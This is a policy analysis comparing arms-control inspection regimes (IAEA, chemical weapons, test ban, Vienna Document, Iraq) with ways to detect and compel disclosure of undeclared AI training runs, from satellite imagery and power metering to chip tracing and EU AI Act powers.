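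This was the first time in 20 years that the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* says concrete action is unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the attackers of disrupting inspections and then using the disruption as a pretext. His accusation fits the dispute over the bombed plants better than it fits the original finding, which concerned events before the war.

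Grossi's next report, on 13 November 2026, recorded no breakthrough. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran had told the IAEA inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted. Inspectors had visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September. JNS calls this their only visit to Iran since the 2025 strikes, but the IAEA's June report describes an earlier one. The IAEA expressed "increasing concern" about the plant at Isfahan. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that "gradual, technical steps" could allow inspectors to return.

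## Treaties in which access depends less on evidence

The IAEA had to explain its suspicions about Varamin and Marivan, then waited about seven months for Iran to agree to visits. Some other arms-control agreements require less explanation. One lets a single government start an inspection, another requires a vote on the evidence within four days, and a third gives every member a few inspections a year to use as it likes. The Security Council went further with Iraq, ordering it to open any place the inspectors chose.

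### Chemical weapons: inspection by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. Article IX, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, in another member state.

The accuser must describe the suspected breach and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete, but nobody has to decide whether the accusation is likely to be true. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, at least 31 of its 41 members (three-quarters) must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Without those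 31 votes, the inspection goes ahead.

The convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a timetable that gives the accused state little warning:

- The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The accuser can keep the exact location secret until then.
- Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
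- Within 36 hours of their arrival, it must bring them to the edge of the site.
- If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they have another 72 hours to settle it.
- The state must let inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they arrived in the country.

If inspectors give the minimum notice, the state must open the site within five days of learning which one they want to see, compared with 24 days from the written request under the 2015 Iran agreement. The state could still have up to a day to move things before anyone records the traffic. At the site, inspectors can check departing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars leaving, so someone could carry out a computer drive in a pocket.

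The state must let inspectors onto the site by the deadline, but they have to negotiate what they see inside. The state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a set share of the buildings instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room isn't used for anything the treaty bans. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

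The convention discourages abuse mostly after an inspection has taken place. The Council reviews each inspection and, if it finds that the accusing state abused its right to request one, considers making that state pay some of the cost. An honest mistake carries no formal penalty. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not join the inspection team. The accusing state can propose an observer, and the accused state may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

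No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead asked for other kinds of mission, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Yet OPCW investigations found that Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) discusses the Syrian case after an attack on the town of Douma that killed about 43 people, and calls requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory".

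Members do use a milder procedure in Article IX, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request of this kind that France submitted in March 2026.

The OPCW might also struggle to meet the convention's deadlines. In May 2025, 51 members had yet to name the airport or border crossing that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. In November 2026 the organisation's head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it might suspend its activities from 1 January 2027 for lack of money, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). These problems are recent, so they can't explain why nobody used the power in the 1990s.

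### Nuclear tests: 30 votes out of 51

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States, have not. Nobody has therefore carried out an inspection under it, so its rules show only what negotiators were willing to accept on paper.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023), a state's request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, on technical information the state has lawfully collected by its own means, such as satellites, or on both. An informant's report would not be enough by itself. This restriction suits nuclear tests because, unlike a secret chemical laboratory, a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, both of which instruments can detect from far away.

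Only a state can request an inspection, however clear the data are. The accused state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions, and the Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. The inspection needs at least 30 votes from the Council's 51 members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The short deadlines make sense because aftershocks and some radioactive traces fade quickly.

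One political bloc would struggle to supply the thirty votes a request needs. The treaty divides the seats among six regions, and the three largest have 29 in total, so a request needs support from at least four regions to succeed. North America and Western Europe together have ten seats.

The treaty in effect makes an inspection hard to start but fairly easy to continue. After the first 25 days the team sends a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. It can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. Drilling requires a separate majority vote.

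If the Council is divided, with 40% of members supporting a request, 40% opposing it and 20% abstaining, a chemical inspection goes ahead but a nuclear-test inspection doesn't. The test-ban treaty has heavier penalties for abuse. If its Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend that state's right to request inspections and bar it from serving on the Council for a time.

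### Inspections by quota

When an agreement sets a quota of inspections, a state can request one without accusing another state of a violation or presenting evidence of one. The Vienna Document, an agreement on military activities in Europe between members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, obliges each state to accept up to three inspections a year of an area that another member chooses. Inspectors can enter the country about 36 hours after making the request and have 48 hours to inspect the area. No state has to accept more than one of these inspections a year from the same country.

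Governments used these inspections routinely for decades, partly because a request offended nobody. A quota also lets a government that has a tip use an ordinary inspection to check the area it suspects. The request looks like all the others, so it doesn't reveal the tip or who supplied it.

The inspections are common partly because they require little of the host. The host may keep visitors away from sensitive points and military installations, which are often what a suspicious neighbour most wants to see. Three visits a year also cover very little of a large country. If a state had 1,000 possible hiding places and inspectors visited three at random, they would have a 0.3% chance of visiting the one in use. A quota therefore does little to expose a hidden site unless a government already has a good idea where to look.

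Bilateral treaties have gone further, but mainly at declared sites. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and its Soviet counterpart at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to present evidence before checking a truck, but both had agreed on the factories in advance.

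### Iraq under Security Council orders

The Security Council imposed the widest access of all on Iraq. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, let inspectors go to any site they designated as well as those Iraq declared. After Iraq obstructed them, Resolution 707 in August demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any area, building, record or vehicle they wanted to inspect. Inspectors did not have to justify each choice to Iraq because the Council had made its judgement about the country as a whole. The strength of the evidence mattered only for deciding where to go first.

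Iraq still resisted inspections. In September 1991 its soldiers held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The team's legal rights were about as strong as they could be and were backed by the threat of renewed bombing, but it depended on Iraqi soldiers to let it through. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

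Resolution 1441 restored and extended inspectors' rights in November 2002, adding private interviews with officials. Kelley writes that Iraq then completely reversed course and cooperated extensively in a futile attempt to delay an invasion. The IAEA had a large standing team for Iraq by then and, according to Kelley, thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained. Unlimited access had given inspectors a reliable answer, but the United States and its allies had already reached a different conclusion, and they invaded in March 2003.

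The precedent is hard to repeat, because the 1991 order came after a military defeat and none of the five permanent members used its veto.

### Goldschmidt's proposal

Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted to give inspectors some of the powers they had in Iraq without a war first. In *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing preventively with non-compliance*, he proposed that the Security Council agree in advance on how to respond to any state that the IAEA reported for non-compliance. At the IAEA's request, the Council would "automatically" adopt a binding resolution giving inspectors wider access until they had settled the outstanding questions.

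Goldschmidt's draft protocol would let inspectors go anywhere in the country to check for anything undeclared. The state would have 24 hours to admit them or to answer a question about a particular place. Inspectors could record interviews and take away original documents for forensic analysis. They could look around an undeclared site on their first visit, whereas the Additional Protocol initially limits them to environmental sampling. Goldschmidt says this limit is why the IAEA arranged earlier, informal "visits" to Parchin instead of requesting complementary access.

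Iran had given him good reasons to want deadlines. In March 2003 it kept inspectors out of a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company by saying no keys were available. In May the IAEA mentioned reports about a site called Lashkar Ab'ad, which turned out to be a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers. Iran dismantled the equipment that month and didn't let inspectors in until August.

If a state defied the first resolution, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and then tell other countries to stop supplying it with arms. Goldschmidt thinks that if this system had existed before 2003, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003 instead of February 2006, because Iran could no longer have bargained with its cooperation. But governments may take longer to agree to a report if they know it will trigger heavy consequences.

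The consequences would also be less automatic than Goldschmidt suggests. The Council would still have to adopt a new resolution for each country, and a permanent member could veto it despite having promised not to block it. The 2015 Iran agreement avoided this problem by making the return of sanctions automatic. Goldschmidt's plan would work better if the advance resolution itself imposed the protocol on any state the Board reported.

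Even then, the protocol would apply only after the IAEA had reported a state, and the Board could delay its report, as it did with Iran in 2025. The Security Council has never adopted his proposal.

| Procedure | What starts it | Decision rule | Deadline | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA complementary access, undeclared place | A question or inconsistency | IAEA decides | Normally 24 hours' notice | Rare |
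| IAEA special inspection | Inadequate information from the state | State must agree; the Board can demand access by majority vote | None fixed | One at the state's request, one refused |
| 2015 Iran agreement | IAEA concern that Iran has not resolved | Five of eight votes if talks fail | 24 days from written request | None known |
| Chemical challenge inspection | One state's request, with its supporting information | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it within 12 hours | Entry within 108 hours of arrival | None by July 2025 |
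| Test-ban inspection | One state's request, based on technical evidence | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours | Arrival within six days of request | None; treaty not in force |
| Vienna Document inspection | One state's request, without evidence | Host must accept up to its quota | About 36 hours | Routine for decades |
| Security Council orders on Iraq | A Council decision about the whole country | Nine of 15 votes and no veto; inspectors then choose sites | Immediate | Extensive, 1991–98 and 2002–03 |
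| Goldschmidt's proposal | An IAEA report of non-compliance | A new Council resolution for each state | 24 hours | Never adopted |

### Does a low threshold lead to inspections?

A low formal threshold for evidence has not been enough to produce inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires less evidence for a challenge inspection than the IAEA's rules require for a special inspection, but its members have used the power even less. The right to a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but it didn't deter Syria's.

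The usual explanation is that accusing another state is politically damaging, and the pattern of use largely supports it. Governments regularly used Vienna Document inspections, which involve no accusation. Most complementary access has been at declared nuclear sites, where the IAEA can request it without a suspicion. Inspectors in Iraq used their rights heavily after the Security Council had already condemned the country, so another inspection added little to the accusation. These inspections also differ in other ways, especially in how much the host has to reveal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

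The harm from a mistaken demand matters more when one government bears it alone. In the earlier example, the benefit of exposing a violation was 20 times the harm of a mistaken demand and a visit had an even chance of success, so a 9% probability of a violation was enough to justify a demand. Suppose the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention share that benefit equally, while the accuser bears all the harm of a mistake. The accuser's share of the benefit is then only about a tenth of that harm, and it would want to be about 95% sure before acting. Equal shares are unrealistic, since a threatened neighbour gains far more than a distant country. But even a state that received half the benefit would want a probability of about 17%, nearly twice the 9% that would be enough for the members as a group.

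Some governments make the accusation and still don't request an inspection, so political consequences don't explain every case. In November 2026 Britain told the convention's members that Russia had used a nerve agent on British soil and was using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* shows that Britain wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine. Britain had already faced the diplomatic consequences of accusing Russia, but it probably had little to gain from a challenge inspection, because investigators can examine samples and victims in Ukraine with that country's consent. An inspection in Russia would require the location of a site that still held evidence, and Russia could refuse to open it. If inspectors found nothing, Russia could cite the result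 for years.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors suggest instead that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. A patron can do little in the OPCW's Executive Council, where no state has a veto. Russia doesn't have a seat, and in November 2026 it failed to win one for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A patron can still block penalties in the Security Council or retaliate against the accuser elsewhere, which makes an inspection less useful. But this doesn't explain why no one has requested an inspection of a state without such a patron.

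The same authors want a future AI treaty to let unusual technical data trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would solve part of the problem, but members would still have to agree on how many false alarms to tolerate. The IAEA's experience suggests that demanding an inspection can be politically difficult even when no government makes an accusation, since states treat a special inspection as an accusation although the IAEA's own staff request it. If inspections were frequent and required no suspicion, inspectors could more easily visit a suspected site without singling out its owner.

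## What could show that an undeclared training run is under way

A developer could carry out a secret training run in a data centre that inspectors don't know exists, or in a declared data centre among other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, and each calls for different evidence. Satellites may photograph a hidden data centre, but a declared one looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing. Job records might expose undeclared work there, but a developer would not provide them for a site it is hiding.

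### How big is the target?

Suppose developers must declare any run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and one of them secretly starts a run of that size, planned to last 100 days. The size of the site follows in four steps:

1. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips.
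3. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, which makes 20 megawatts (MW) in total. The rest of the servers and the network add about 74%, a figure taken from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation tracks data centres. The total is now 35 MW.
4. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20% at an efficient site, for a total of about 42 MW. At a less efficient site they add 40%, which makes 49 MW.

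Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so this one would cost about $1.3 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for other chips and run sizes. It counts newer chips as "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The two Omaha rows use figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* for a site that mixes several generations of Google's chips.

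| 100-day run | H100-equivalents | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 29,000 | 42 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips at Omaha in September 2026 | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips projected for Omaha in 2028 | 29,000 | 15 MW |
| 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that 200,000 H100s could do | 200,000 | About 300 MW |

The first row is the size of the largest runs in 2024, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The last row is based on Colossus, the data centre in Memphis where the company xAI trains its models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists it as having 200,000 chips and a planned 300 MW of power. A frontier run that used all of Colossus for 100 days would therefore be about seven times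 the size of the one in the example.

The site to be detected is likely to get smaller. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed. If the chips still reached 40% of that peak, the run would need half as many chips, and the site would draw less than 8 MW instead of 15 MW. A developer willing to let the run take 200 days could halve the site's power again.

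Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that developers can split a large run between several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. Inspectors would then have to look for several small sites instead of one big one.

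### What a hidden data centre looks like from outside

Large data centres have to get rid of a lot of heat, so most have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size is unlikely to have all three.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably reveal a data centre above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide it. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A 10 MW site typically has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on a building that small. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of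 chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container.

By this estimate, the 42 MW site in the example would be easy to see and a 15 MW site would be barely visible. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example.

Data centres can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with news, permits and company statements, estimated in December 2026 that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably not being hidden, so a data centre's absence from public lists is little reason for suspicion.

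Images are better for checking a statement about a known site than for searching a country. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15. Such comparisons can establish an inconsistency without anyone entering the site, but the company may only have exaggerated its progress or ignored a local permit.

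Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. Its errors are larger when it mistakes one kind of cooling for another, and it once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building that was far too small to use that much.

Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, but there is still little public evidence on how well they work. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research, and notes that a satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The satellite's operator, SatVu, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect when a data centre starts up, but that is a sales claim. Heat could at best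 show that a site is running and perhaps roughly how hard.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own power station might not appear in them.

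Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. This should help to find data centres, but it is much less useful for detecting training, because the cooling, heat and electricity use could equally come from ordinary cloud computing, in which a company rents out computers to run other people's software. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even a data centre full of AI chips may not be used for training at the time, since, according to Epoch AI, companies also use such sites to experiment with and deploy models.

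### Chips, money and staff

Chip sales narrow the possibilities more, because few buyers need thousands of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million untraced. Those would still be enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example, if the chips were as fast as H100s and someone had brought them together.

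Most untraced chips probably have harmless owners, such as small cloud companies that publish little. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where the chip is or who uses it. AI developers often rent chips from larger companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

Customs records can show where chips enter a country. A surge of imports far beyond the needs of a region's declared data centres is a good reason to ask where the chips are, and the importer should be able to answer with serial numbers and an address. Wasil and colleagues write that such a surge would indicate a violation, but that is too strong, because the buyer may be stocking up before a price rise, reselling the chips abroad or waiting for a building to be finished.

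Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a bank's report that led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller effort to estimate Ukraine's computing capacity from public procurement records. Building a $1.3 billion data centre should generate many invoices and loan records. But if a developer rents its chips, its payments may show only ordinary purchases of cloud services.

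Staff can reveal what the computers are doing, which the other sources cannot. An engineer might know the name of a run, when it began and which chips it uses. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch.

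Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. They consider its effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government that is breaking an agreement can also punish informants far more severely than a bank can. The value of interviews also depends on how well people lie. Intelligence agencies may learn more, but other countries will find their reports hard to check, as the argument over the Iranian documents showed.

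An informant may be mistaken or hold a grudge. Most engineers see only part of a company's work and may not know what it has declared. A useful report therefore includes details that inspectors can check against other sources, such as the building, the date and the number of chips.

### What happens inside a declared data centre

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments, on their own, can learn in broad terms what a rival is doing with AI, but are unlikely to learn reliably what its computers are calculating. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort. Inspectors need the operator's cooperation, at least to install meters and see records.

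The simplest check is to add up the declared work and compare it with the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days in 100 days. Suppose the operator declares jobs that used 6 million and attributes 1 million to repairs and idle time. The remaining 3 million would be just enough for the example run, which needs 2.9 million.

The gap may only reflect poor measurement, as can happen when uranium is missing from a laboratory's accounts. Chips break down, sit idle for lack of customers or repeat work after a crash. Overheating and network congestion can slow a job by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. Baker and colleagues list calculating how efficiently a site should run as an unsolved problem. Without that figure, inspectors can't tell whether an operator is inefficient or dishonest.

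An independent electricity meter can measure a data centre's energy use, but this may not reveal how much computing is being done. Wasil and colleagues (2024) thought it should be possible to convert energy use into a reasonable estimate of computing, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that the estimate can be very poor, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the data and the type of arithmetic, both of which the operator controls.

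Kimpson and colleagues measure how much work a site could hide as a share of the most it could compute using its declared type of arithmetic. They calculate that, in the worst case, a site could hide work equal to 116% of this capacity even if inspectors have confirmed the type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster type. In an actual test, the researchers hid 41%. The worst case falls to 34% if inspectors can repeat the declared work on their own chips and measure the energy it takes. But inspectors must also know how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method of checking that is ready for use. If they don't know the speed, the worst case stays near 100%.

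The limit falls to 5.9% with every further restriction they consider, but some of these restrictions rest on assumptions about the hidden work that inspectors could not check. At a site with 200,000 H100s, 5.9% of the computing capacity is about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the A100 result carries over to newer chips, the whole run in the example could go undetected in the energy record of a site the size of Colossus.

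A faster power meter, taking at least two readings a second, can detect the regular cycle of training. The chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and they repeat this about once a second. Chips running a trained model to answer users' questions have no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow the cycle as it speeds up and slows down.

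In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a rule that combines a day's recordings, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. Even against the most effective disguise they tried, this rule detected 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

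These results are promising but come from simulated data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but nobody has checked the simulated question-answering against a real site. Training also used about 90% of the power for computing in the simulations, so the results apply best to a data centre used mostly for one training run.

The method detects a regular cycle, and training is only one possible cause. Servers that only process users' prompts may produce a similar cycle, as may bulk testing of a finished model, a program unrelated to AI, or small training jobs that the operator is allowed to run. The cycle alone doesn't show how large a job is. Inspectors could compare when the cycle occurs with the declared jobs, and ask about any cycle that appears when the site was supposedly only answering users.

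### Why nuclear evidence lasts longer

Inspectors can find uranium particles years after a state has cleaned a building, but training leaves no comparable trace. Once an operator has cleared a chip's memory, inspectors can't sample the chip to show that it trained a model last month.

A trained model is also easier to move than nuclear material. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its owner can quickly copy them to another country or delete them. North Korea could easily hide its plutonium, but not the waste from separating it. Training leaves no by-product that is comparably hard to remove.

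Other evidence does last. The developer still has the chips, or has to explain where they went. Utilities keep bills, and suppliers and banks keep records of deliveries and payments. Computers log the jobs they run, but the operator could delete or rewrite those logs. Records that someone else holds are therefore more trustworthy, though they show less about what the chips were doing.

Delay matters more when inspectors suspect an undeclared run at a declared site than when they suspect a hidden data centre. At a declared site, the operator can stop the run and start an ordinary job on the same chips within minutes. The operator of a hidden data centre would have trouble removing 29,000 chips and their cooling equipment before a visit, so inspectors who arrive a month late may still find it. The 24 days that the 2015 Iran agreement allowed is about a quarter of a 100-day run, and the 213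 days that passed before Iran agreed to open Varamin would be enough for two such runs.

Nuclear inspectors can also interpret what they find more easily than AI inspectors can. Uranium enriched close to weapons grade has few civilian uses, and a state needs a good reason to possess any that it hasn't declared. But a hall full of AI chips is normal, so inspectors who get inside still have to find out from logs, stored copies of models and staff what the chips have been doing.

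### When to ask and when to visit

Nobody has measured how often any of these signals would correctly indicate an undeclared training run in a real search, so the judgements below are rough. They follow nuclear practice, where one unexplained fact is enough to justify a question, but a request to visit is justified only if the answer doesn't explain it and there is a particular place to inspect.

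| Evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| An undeclared building with cooling for tens of megawatts | A question to its owner |
| Thousands of AI chips that the buyer has not placed at any declared site | A question to the buyer |
| Both of these, with records linking the chips to the building, and no adequate answer | A visit to the building |
| Enough unexplained chip-days at a declared site for a prohibited run | A question to the operator |
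| A training-like rhythm for a day at a site declared to be only answering users | A question to the operator |
| The rhythm and the missing chip-days on the same dates, and an operator who can't identify the jobs | A visit to the declared site |
| A detailed report from one member of staff | A question that protects the source |
| The same report, with delivery or power records that match its details, and no adequate answer | A visit to the place it names |

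The pairs of evidence that justify a visit are stronger than either piece alone because each piece has a different innocent explanation. A cloud company might well own a large building with heavy cooling, but it should be able to explain why thousands of AI chips went there and were never declared. Bulk testing of a model could explain the rhythm at a declared site, but the operator would then have a record of the tests to compare with the missing chip-days.

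The declaration rule matters as much as the strength of the signals. If developers must declare every large collection of AI chips, an undeclared one breaks the rule whatever it is computing, and inspectors need only show that the chips are probably there. If developers must declare only large training runs, the owner can say that the site does ordinary cloud work, and inspectors can't disprove that with images, heat readings or electricity records. They would then need an informant or some record of the computing work before they had good grounds for a visit.

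## Powers that can already compel an AI developer to open its systems

Good evidence of an unreported training run has limited use unless a law requires the developer to account for it. By December 2026 the European Union had the strongest such law, the AI Act. It lets officials demand documents and access to a model, and a July 2026 amendment lets them enter business premises in some cases. American AI laws rely on audits and reports.

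### What developers must report in the EU

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and its strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. If the Commission discovers a model that the developer did not report, it can classify the model as a systemic risk itself.

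A run just above this threshold can fit in a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably, so the Commission relies largely on developers to report their own runs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing.

The Act also does not cover some training runs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that offers nothing in Europe has no duties to the Commission under the Act. The Act also exempts military and national security work, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it need not report an unreleased model. Article 52 weakens that argument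 because it calls for notice as soon as the developer knows that the threshold will be met. The argument is strongest for a model that the developer never intends to sell.

### From a question to the source code

The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert it to a suspected unreported model. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground fits an unreported model well because the panel need not show that the model is dangerous. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons in the alert.

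The Commission can also request documents and information without an alert or any suspicion, as long as the request has a purpose. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, covers the documents that developers have to keep and any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

The next step is to examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, two grounds for doing so. It may assess compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", and it may "investigate systemic risks at Union level", in particular after an alert from the panel. The words "in particular" mean the AI Office can act on the second ground without an alert.

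"Insufficient" is close to the IAEA's test for a special inspection, that the state's information is "not adequate". In both cases the authority makes the first judgement and doesn't have to prove a violation. But the IAEA then needs the state's agreement, whereas a developer must give access by the Commission's deadline. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but it doesn't need their approval.

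The IAEA has an advantage over the AI Office in that it can ask to see a place. Article 92 gives the AI Office access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Office must have a particular model in mind. A warehouse with too much cooling equipment would justify questions to a developer known to use it, but the Office may not be able to identify a model to ask for.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), once the AI Office has identified a model, it can ask for access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August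 2026.

Access to infrastructure probably means a login rather than a site visit, because Article 92 refers to "technical means and tools". The infrastructure that hosts a finished model may also be in a different building from the chips that trained it. An evaluator could learn how capable a model is without learning how much computing was used to train it, so the training records would matter more in a dispute over an unreported training run.

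A developer can keep the AI Office out by refusing access, but it can be fined under Article 101 for withholding information or access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, roughly the cost of the data centre in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

The Commission can also block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and "a prima facie finding of an infringement". This power is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but much less of one to a company that wants to use the model privately.

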